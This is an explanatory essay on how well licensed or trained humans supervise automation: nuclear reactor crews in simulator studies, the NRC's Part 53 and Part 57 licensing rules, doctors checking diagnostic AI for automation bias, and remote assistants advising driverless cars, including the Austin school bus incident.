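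The accident began with a broken tube in a steam generator. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in the generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam system and may escape from the plant, so the crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it.

In the easier version, radiation alarms indicated the leak. In the harder one, a large steam pipe broke first, setting off its own alarms and automatic responses, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a broken tube were missing. The crews had to infer the leak from other signs, mainly the rising water level in one steam generator, and their procedures were less helpful for this.

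| | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for isolating the steam generator | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews that exceeded it | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Fastest and slowest crews | About 10 and 21 minutes | About 20 and 45 minutes |

The same licensed crews almost always met the time limit in the easier version but met it half the time in the harder one, even though they had five more minutes. The easier version is close to what operators practise, and the licence seems to be a good guide to performance there. The drop in the harder version resembles what happened to Casner's 747 pilots when a familiar emergency took an unfamiliar form.

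Every crew eventually isolated the steam generator, and missing the researchers' limit would not necessarily have damaged a real plant. The crews also worked with the laboratory's computer screens instead of their own control panels, which may have slowed them down. On the other hand, they knew they were in an experiment and expected something to go wrong. With 14 crews, a failure rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between 23% and 77%.

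In a later part of the harder version, the crews opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then closed it, but the valve kept leaking. They had five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose display showed the leaking valve as closed failed to respond in time, while all seven whose display showed it as open succeeded.

A split this clean would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Both groups were licensed and faced the same failed valve and required action, so the difference almost certainly came from the display. The situation also resembles the problem at Three Mile Island, nearly three decades earlier. Five minutes is a strict limit for noticing a slow loss of pressure without a direct sign of its cause, and some of the seven crews might have found the leak with more time. But a safety case that relied on their licences as evidence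 that they would find it within five minutes would have been wrong for all seven.

The analyst teams submitted their predictions without seeing these results. They generally expected crews to do worse on the harder tasks, which can help a designer decide what to fix. But different teams' numerical estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and many were too optimistic about the tasks that crews found hardest.

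Taylor (2014), in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA*, explains that some of this variation came from weak analysis of the events. The analysts found it hard to foresee how an accident would unfold, what would make it difficult and how operators would respond. Such judgements can greatly change a SPAR-H estimate. If an analyst rates the displays in the hard accident as "poor" instead of misleading, and the fault as moderately instead of highly complex, *M* falls from 500 to 40 and the predicted error rate from 83% to 29%. Either change reduces *M* by more than a high training rating, which halves it.

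In a follow-up study on a US plant's training simulator, several teams applied each method, so researchers could separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. Although the teams could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview instructors, analysts who used the same method sometimes reached quite different answers. In its conclusions from the Halden study, the NRC treated the comparison as evidence of each method's strengths and weaknesses. The comparison is also relevant to safety cases, where a reviewer who sees a human error probability of 0.005 should ask which crews have faced something like the event and what their displays showed.

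### Plants that need no operator action for safety

Designers of some new reactors want to avoid this uncertainty by making the operator's response unnecessary. In such a plant, natural circulation might cool the core after a shutdown without pumps, valves or anyone in the control room. Part 53, the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, ties operator licensing to whether the plant needs its operators. Part 53 is optional for applicants and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

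A plant that needs no human action to deal with accidents is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires such a plant to meet its safety criteria "without reliance upon human action for credited event mitigation", and the risk assessment must give the same result. The safety features must also keep working despite any credible operator error, whether an omission or a harmful action. A plant that needed emergency cooling would not qualify if its operators could cut that cooling back, as the operators at Three Mile Island were able to do. The applicant must also show that adequate backup protection requires no important human action.

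Under Part 53, plants that are not self-reliant are "interaction-dependent", as defined in the eCFR, and have a separate set of operator rules. Self-reliant plants use generally licensed operators instead of individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Under a general licence, the regulation itself authorises everyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not examine and license each person.

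| | Traditional licence | General licence at a self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the simulator test for new operators | NRC examiners | The plant's owner, under a programme the NRC has approved |
| NRC's role at that test | Grades the applicant | Must have the opportunity to attend |
| Retesting | Operating test every year, written exam in each cycle of up to 24 months | At intervals set in the approved programme |
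| Keeping in practice | Minimum number of shifts each quarter | The owner's own proficiency programme |

Even the lighter scheme, set out in eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, requires trainees to manipulate the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. Anyone who fails a retest must stop work until they have had remedial training and passed. The owner must keep the exam papers, answers and grades, but may waive any or all exam requirements if the approved programme allows it. A reviewer would therefore need to read that programme before deciding what a pass means.

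Operators at these plants must still be able to evaluate emergency conditions, shut down the reactor, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*. Each year the owner gives the NRC the names of everyone who holds the general licence. The owner must also ensure that the design continues to meet the criteria that justified the lighter rules.

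### Arguments over lighter licensing

If the analysis of a self-reliant plant is correct, the plant would meet its safety criteria even if the operators failed in every accident. Years of training in emergency response would then add to the cost of a small plant with few staff without reducing the calculated risk. The traditional exams were also written for large water-cooled reactors, and much of their content may be irrelevant to a plant cooled by gas or molten salt. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), from another law firm, Orrick, describes Part 53 as more adaptable to such designs.

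The NRC has written guidance for its staff on reviewing exam programmes that owners tailor to their operators' role. A shorter exam on the tasks operators will perform could be better evidence of competence than a longer one on tasks they won't. Draft guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* similarly focuses most of the effort in control room reviews on the human actions that matter most to risk.

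The main objection is that the analysis may be wrong. Many of these designs have little or no operating history, and their risk assessments cover only the events that analysts thought of. Suppose the analysts missed a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years and that only the operators can stop. If operators fail to stop it 10% of the time, it causes an accident once in 100,000 years. If less training raises their failure rate to 50%, it causes an accident once in 20,000 years. The safety case would be the same either way, because it omits the fault. Bainbridge's argument for training the operators of highly successful automation applies here.

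But training helps with an unforeseen fault only if operators can detect it and act on it. In a plant designed so that operators can't disable its safety features, they may also have fewer ways to improvise. General knowledge of how the plant behaves would probably help more than drills on particular accidents, and owners can still teach it under the lighter rules.

Independence is a more practical concern. Under the traditional scheme, the examiners who grade the most realistic part of the test have no stake in staffing the plant. At a self-reliant plant, the owner trains the operators, examines them and needs them on the roster. The NRC can attend the exams, but attending is a weaker check than grading. Having NRC examiners grade a sample of exams would cost much less than having them examine everyone, and would show whether the owner's standard was slipping.

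On balance, the lighter licence is easier to defend than Boeing's assumption about pilots, because applicants must show that the design doesn't need a human response before they can provide less evidence that operators will respond correctly. It would make sense to keep stricter operator requirements at the first plants of each type until they have run long enough to test the analysis.

### One operator for several reactors

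The NRC's proposed Part 57 for very small reactors, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May 2026, would let applicants include design features and programmes for running a reactor remotely or autonomously. It would also change the rules on operator licensing, according to an NRC summary. Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

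Operator licensing may change at existing plants too. In September 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor rules that would, among other changes, add flexibility in licensing control room staff (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The overhaul carries out an executive order directing the NRC to modernise its rules. At the end of October, a rule on reusing government test data became the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*), so the proposed changes for operators seem not to have been in force by then.

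An operator overseeing a fleet of ten reactors would get more practice than one overseeing a single reactor. If each reactor needs attention once a year, the operator has something to do about every five weeks. But an earthquake, a grid failure or a fault in shared software could affect all ten at once, leaving the operator with ten sets of alarms. Passing a simulator test on one reactor would show very little about whether the operator could handle this. The developer would need to validate the job with several reactors in trouble at the same time.

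## Doctors checking diagnostic AI

Doctors who use diagnostic AI supervise a system that only gives advice. The software marks a suspicious area on a scan or names a likely disease, and the doctor accepts or corrects the suggestion. A doctor reviewing advice usually has much more time than a driver who has to take control of a car. A doctor who catches wrong advice in five minutes might still brake too late when supervising a car, so the comparison with physical systems is limited.

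Medicine helps separate the effect of expertise from that of time pressure. Doctors have years of professional training and time to think, but no alarm warns them when a diagnostic AI's advice is wrong, and wrong advice looks just like right advice. If expertise alone could protect a supervisor against a machine's errors, it should do so for doctors.

Extra time may not make doctors less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of a wrong AI estimate. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, although the experts' estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry.

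### Mammograms with deliberately wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects radiologists from this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next, and gave them a suggested rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

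| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice | 95% range for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 10% to 29% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 17% to 33% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 34% to 57% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. They account for differences between radiologists but not for the choice of mammograms, so the real uncertainty is greater.

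The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), resisted wrong advice much better than the others. They still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. All three groups did about equally well with correct advice, so a test that used only correct advice would have missed this difference.

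The experiment is technologically out of date, and no AI produced the advice. The researchers simulated an image-reading program that suggested a BI-RADS rating and displayed a heatmap of the mammogram, and the radiologists believed it was real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, partly because the software was simulated. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The results are evidence of how radiologists treat advice, but not of how often a current system would mislead them.

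A lower error rate would make the problem harder to see. Suppose the AI is wrong on one mammogram in 20 and the radiologists respond as they did in the experiment. The overall accuracy of the very experienced group would be

0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5% ≈ 80.5%

and that of the inexperienced group about 76.7%. A gap of 26 percentage points on the cases with wrong advice shrinks to four points overall. A hospital that audited only average accuracy might conclude that its junior staff were nearly as good at checking the AI. They might also check less carefully as errors became rarer, as Koopman and Osyk expected of test drivers.

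### How far experience protects

In most other experiments, experience also helped, but the size of the benefit varied. Experts did best in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of these scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the false alarms. Very experienced readers averaged 63% with or without the false alarms, but this result is based on 30 ratings by three people.

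*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also reports an advantage for qualified staff. When the AI was wrong, radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3%, compared with 9.6% for students.

A mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan gives weaker support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that his team shifted 30% of a real AI's ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists. The two most experienced followed the altered advice in 30% of cases and the two least experienced in 42%. The difference is seven decisions out of 60, which could easily be chance.

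Pesapane's team also tested whether it helps doctors to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. When the advice came first, the radiologists wrongly followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 34%. Reading first seems to have helped very little, although it does leave a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's advice.

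An AI tool's effect on readers also depends on the kind of error it makes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham with a commercial AI tool. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. On healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

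These readers could reject a false alarm because they could examine what the machine had marked. When the machine missed a cancer, they had to notice it without any signal, like Vasquez in Tempe, and the absence of a mark may have reassured them. Eye tracking showed that they made about 6% fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers than when they had read alone. That seems too small to explain the whole fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and judged it harmless.

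### Errors the doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, because some cases are hard for both doctors and AI to judge correctly. Dratsch's radiologists had AI advice on every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 with wrong advice they would have misjudged on their own.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as an AI, with and without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in randomly chosen cases. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see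 it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

Only the 17-point difference could be an effect of the advice, and it could also be due to chance (p = 0.09). Counting every shared error as automation bias in a safety case would therefore exaggerate the bias. But a doctor who makes the same error as the AI does not catch it, whatever the cause, so 55.8% is the relevant figure for judging whether the doctor will catch the AI's mistakes.

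### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

General medical training may be the wrong kind for this task, since a doctor can know a disease well but know little about how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

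The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished, along with conventional reference material. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors scored the diagnosis, the reasoning and the proposed next steps without knowing which group a physician was in.

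| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The average includes three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 28 points. The physicians were also free to ignore the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

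The trial can't measure the effect of the course, because every participant had taken it. The two groups differed only in the advice they received, so the 14-point drop is the effect of wrong advice on trained physicians. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, which would make the course very valuable, or the same 14, which would make it useless against this problem. The result rules out only the claim that a physician with this certificate won't be misled by wrong advice.

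The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

### Trained and untrained reviewers

Measuring the effect of training requires a comparison group that did not receive it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, made such a comparison with 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital. All the students attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and then a 25-minute workshop on real cases. A randomly chosen half attended a version of the workshop in which the lecturer also explained an AI's annotations on the scans. The students then judged whether growths on 30 chest scans were cancerous, and half of each group had the AI's help.

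The students who had trained with the AI rejected its correct advice 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for students from the ordinary workshop. But they were no better at rejecting its wrong advice (65.5% against 66.7%, p = 0.716). The training's true effect on rejecting wrong advice could plausibly be anything from a loss of about eight percentage points to a gain of about five, so a large benefit is unlikely.

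The experiment found no effect on catching errors, but the training was still useful. He and colleagues point out that if the students had only become more familiar with the AI, they should have accepted more of its wrong advice too. They didn't, and their diagnoses were more accurate overall. The workshop didn't teach them how the AI fails, so the experiment doesn't show whether a course that did would help them catch errors.

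Training doctors on known AI errors would resemble fault injection for test drivers, which uses staged failures. Pesapane's team recommends teaching radiologists about common AI failures and reviewing cases in which the radiologists and the AI disagreed. This seems sensible, but the team's experiment did not test it.

### Warnings, explanations and traffic lights

Warnings cost less than training courses, and Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease by the colour of most of the cells. The AI made systematic errors that were easy to see. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than those told that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing.

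In the second experiment, a general warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias later, when they worked alone. But in the third, people with a warning and an AI still made more errors than people with no AI. The experiments suggest that an honest description of the error rate helps somewhat, though they can't show how doctors would respond to a warning about a real disease. The benefit matters because the European Union's AI law relies on competent human overseers.

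Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help doctors catch an AI's mistakes. In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI reduced the share of its wrong advice that radiologists followed from 36% to 18%. The sessions with heatmaps came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. An earlier study, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, found no clear benefit. Clinicians using a biased AI were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the AI relying on irrelevant details such as low bone density, but the clinicians' accuracy did not recover.

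A wrong explanation can also be persuasive. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, in which misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy.

The most promising result comes from a trial of ratings meant to help physicians decide which AI advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained inserted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families and shown with a coloured traffic light.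 These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

All 72 had AI training, so the benefit was in addition to anything their course had taught them. Like an alarm, the traffic light makes a problem easier to notice, but the physician still has to work out what is wrong. It depends on the other models not making the same mistake. If all three shared an error, a green light could make the physician less careful. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

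### Better diagnoses and poor error-catching

AI sometimes gives doctors wrong advice, but doctors with AI often do better than doctors without it. In the family doctors' consultations, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's first three 74.6% of the time with AI and 62.3% without, a gain of 12.3 points (95% range 2.7 to 22.6). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without AI could not look anything up, which probably inflated the gain. But an analysis of 43 clinical trials, reported in Smithsonian magazine, also found that colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps than conventional ones.

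*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the clearest figures, from a trial by the developers of an AI for lung tissue. Doctors diagnosed the same cases with and without the AI, producing 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. The AI helped them correct 477 diagnoses that they got wrong alone, while they got only 32 wrong with it that they got right alone. Their accuracy rose from about 83% to 91%.

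The same trial gives much less support to the idea that doctors catch the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings, and in 93 of these the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis. The doctors therefore stopped at most 27 of the 120 errors. Plant engineers would say that the doctors reduced the risk from wrong advice by a factor of about 1.3 at most, far below the factor of ten that a well-prepared operator can be credited with.

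Most of those 93 were hard cases, and the doctors had also got 81 of them wrong without AI. That leaves at most 39 readings in which a doctor who was right without AI received wrong advice. The doctor ended up agreeing with the AI in 12 of these, or at least 31%, which is close to the rate among Pesapane's radiologists. The 12 make up only 0.2% of all readings, but that figure mostly reflects how seldom this AI was wrong.

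The doctors made more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. They gave 460 wrong diagnoses with the AI's help, but the AI was wrong only 120 times, so they did not adopt a correct suggestion in at least 340 readings. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies by Cabitza and colleagues in which ignoring good advice was also more common and more harmful than following bad advice. A course that taught doctors only to be suspicious of the AI could lead them to reject even more correct suggestions.

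A safety case can therefore cite this trial as good evidence that doctors diagnose better with the AI, but not as evidence that a qualified doctor will catch the AI's errors.

### Experience with the AI

Doctors' responses to an AI tool also change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%.

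The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Agreement rates can't settle this because they don't show who was right. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of missed clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. If both groups hold the same certificate, it can't be used to tell which radiologists are checking the AI's work.

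Regular use of diagnostic AI can improve or weaken the skill doctors need to check it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an AI reviewed clinicians' decisions and alerted them to possible mistakes. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the AI's first review raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those who never saw them. The clinicians seem to have learned from the feedback, at least by the AI's own standard. But in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after using AI routinely.

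The difference may depend on whether the doctor or the AI works first. The primary care clinicians made their own decisions before receiving comments, so they kept practising, while an AI that marks polyps during the examination does part of the searching for the doctor. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason.

A hospital could test whether its doctors are still checking the AI's output. A second radiologist who hasn't seen that output could reread a random sample of scans on which the first radiologist and the AI agreed. The sample should include plenty of scans on which the AI found nothing, since Chen's readers missed the most cancers when the tool had given no warning.

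## Remote assistants for driverless cars

A remote assistant advises a driverless car from an office that may be thousands of miles away. If the car has stopped behind a parked lorry, for example, the assistant might suggest a way round. The car's software decides whether to use the advice, whereas a doctor who receives advice from software decides whether to follow it.

Few people outside the industry knew about this work until February 2026, when Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies to ask who their assistants were and how the companies trained them. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether the assistants held US driving licences, even though the job normally involves no driving.

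### Advising, moving and monitoring

A person working remotely can advise a driverless car, move it, or watch it continuously. A House bill from Representative Fong's office defines remote assistance as event-driven information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip. It defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who can operate the vehicle.

"Event-driven" means that the assistant does nothing until the car sends a request. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes such a job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. A truck sends a request for help with something like an unusual road closure, the assistant offers information or advice, and the truck acts on it only if it can do so safely. This arrangement relies on the software to notice problems. Assistants don't have to keep the long, uneventful watch that Vasquez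 had in Tempe, but they can't help with a problem the software fails to recognise, because the truck sends no request.

Advice can still strongly affect what the vehicle does. In its reply, May Mobility explained that its assistants can approve plans that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The software must also accept the plan, but the assistant's approval lifts a restriction that engineers imposed.

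Moving a car remotely is closer to driving. As a last resort, Tesla's assistants can take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's reply. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. Driving skill and video delay both matter for this task. At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres a second, so if the picture is 0.3 seconds old, the car is 1.3 metres ahead of where it appears.

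Continuous monitoring is the task most like a test driver's job, and Waymo says its remote assistants don't do it. Zoox wrote that its team monitors its robotaxis, but that nobody is "in the loop" until a car asks for help. If a company's safety case relies on assistants noticing trouble across a reliable fleet, the company needs to measure their attention over whole shifts, for the reasons Koopman and Osyk gave. A company that relies only on the assistants' advice needs to show how often that advice is right.

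### What the companies disclosed

The companies replied between 17 February and 26 March, and Markey's staff asked follow-up questions. The table combines the replies with the results in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | Training and tests described | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Coursework, shadowing, practice, skill assessments | Not given |
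| May Mobility | Michigan | US | Multi-day course, scored simulations, supervised work with live vehicles | 100 to 140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | US | Qualification programmes, without details | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Classroom and driving instruction, simulated cases, a team leader's approval | Not given |
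| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Philippine for the overseas half | A certification test for each type of request, retraining every six months | 150 in the US, 250 overseas |
| Zoox | United States | US | Training to California's rules, regular tests and audits | Worst case 333 |

Only Waymo used overseas staff, and they made up about half of its assistants. Markey's office called this an unprecedented safety risk, arguing that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US exam because the rules of the road differ.

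The companies mostly described process evidence, such as courses, tests and audits. None gave a pass rate or said how often its assistants were right, though several do collect performance evidence. May Mobility reviews a database of its assistants' interactions and turns poorly handled ones into training simulations. Tesla audits a random selection of requests and takes an assistant off duty for coaching if the audit reveals a gap in knowledge.

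Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. May Mobility's schedule fits the research on vigilance better, although answering requests all day poses a different problem from watching a quiet screen. Both companies log their assistants' sessions, so they could check whether answers get worse towards the end of a shift.

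All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants help. Waymo and May Mobility also withheld their internal operating policies and any incidents in which remote assistance had played a part, calling both confidential business information. Motional said remote assistance had not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss.

Markey's office took the refusals as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied that the number of requests isn't material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. That is a fair objection to judging the software by the number of requests, but it doesn't apply to the number of answers that changed what a car did. Competitors could learn from that number too, so a company might reasonably want to give it to a regulator in confidence.

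Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, because its software had become better at getting round them. An assistant who qualified in 2022 would have shown competence mainly in a task that was rare by 2026.

### Delay

Markey's office considered the variation in delays a serious risk and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledged that no research or federal standard had established how long a delay is dangerous when remote assistants give advice rather than drive.

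For most advice, the assistant's thinking time matters far more than the connection delay. Waymo says its assistants answer requests within seconds on average. If an assistant needs five seconds to look and respond, Waymo's typical delays bring the total to 5.3 seconds from a US centre and 5.5 from the Philippines. The extra 0.2 seconds is a weak argument against using overseas staff to give advice, but it would be a much stronger one if they drove the cars remotely.

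Waymo's figures are medians, however, so half of its transmissions take longer, and nobody outside the company knows how much longer. Even with a median of 150 milliseconds, one message in a hundred could arrive several seconds late. The companies say that a car that loses its connection will stop somewhere safe or pull over, so a broken link is less worrying than a slow one that still delivers out-of-date pictures.

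### Waymo's defence

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) appeared on the same day as the company's letter to Markey. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet was driving more than four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo checks applicants' driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. The vision and spatial assessments are more relevant to reading a street scene on a screen than the parking manoeuvre in a driving test is.

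More complex work goes to an Event Response Team based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions and emergency services. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a student who had run into the road near a school. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Handling such incidents takes composure and clear speech, which a driving test doesn't examine either.

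Waymo mainly argues that the car stays in control and can reject an assistant's advice. In an example from its letter, an assistant suggested a route around an obstacle, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. It moved once the road was clear. Waymo says it checks that this protection works in every software release.

Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one site and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance on remote assistance. This is more than the other six companies reported. The audit makes the training records more credible, but it doesn't establish how often the assistants answer correctly. Waymo measures that, along with how long each request takes, but has not published the results.

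### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, five weeks before Waymo's letter, a remote assistant gave one of the company's cars a wrong answer, according to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars on the bus's side of the road then drove past it.

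The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

The software had therefore stopped the car correctly, and the assistant's answer preceded an illegal and potentially dangerous move. Most of the supervisors in earlier cases failed to correct a machine's error, but this one gave a wrong answer to a machine that had acted correctly. Zoox had pointed Markey to public crash reports for any such problems, but this mistake would not have appeared in one because there was no crash.

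Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. These questions reflect the two main complaints about overseas staff, but neither complaint seems to explain this error. The assistant was at one of Waymo's American sites and so probably held a US licence, though the NTSB has not said. The NTSB has not reported the connection delay either, but the bus had been standing there while four cars went by, so a picture a few tenths of a second old would probably have shown much the same scene.

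The office also asked why the car followed unsafe advice when every company had said its software would not. A likely explanation is that the car can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If an assistant proposes a path, the software can compare it with the cyclists and vehicles its sensors detect. But the software requests help with a question such as whether a bus has its signals on because its own interpretation is uncertain, so it may have little evidence to contradict the answer.

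A plant engineer would say that the two safeguards are not independent. Suppose assistants give a wrong answer 1% of the time and the software normally rejects 95% of bad advice. If the safeguards were independent, one answer in 2,000 would lead to a bad manoeuvre. But for questions the software can't settle by itself, the rejection rate might be close to zero, which would raise the figure to about one in 100. Waymo could reduce the risk without better assistants, for instance by having the car wait until the bus moves off whenever there is doubt.

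One preliminary account can't show how often assistants make such mistakes, or why this assistant did. The assistant may have had a poor view, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. Assistants also may not have been the main problem. Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and Waymo responded in December 2025 with a recall to update the software. The recall suggests that software errors caused many of those passes.

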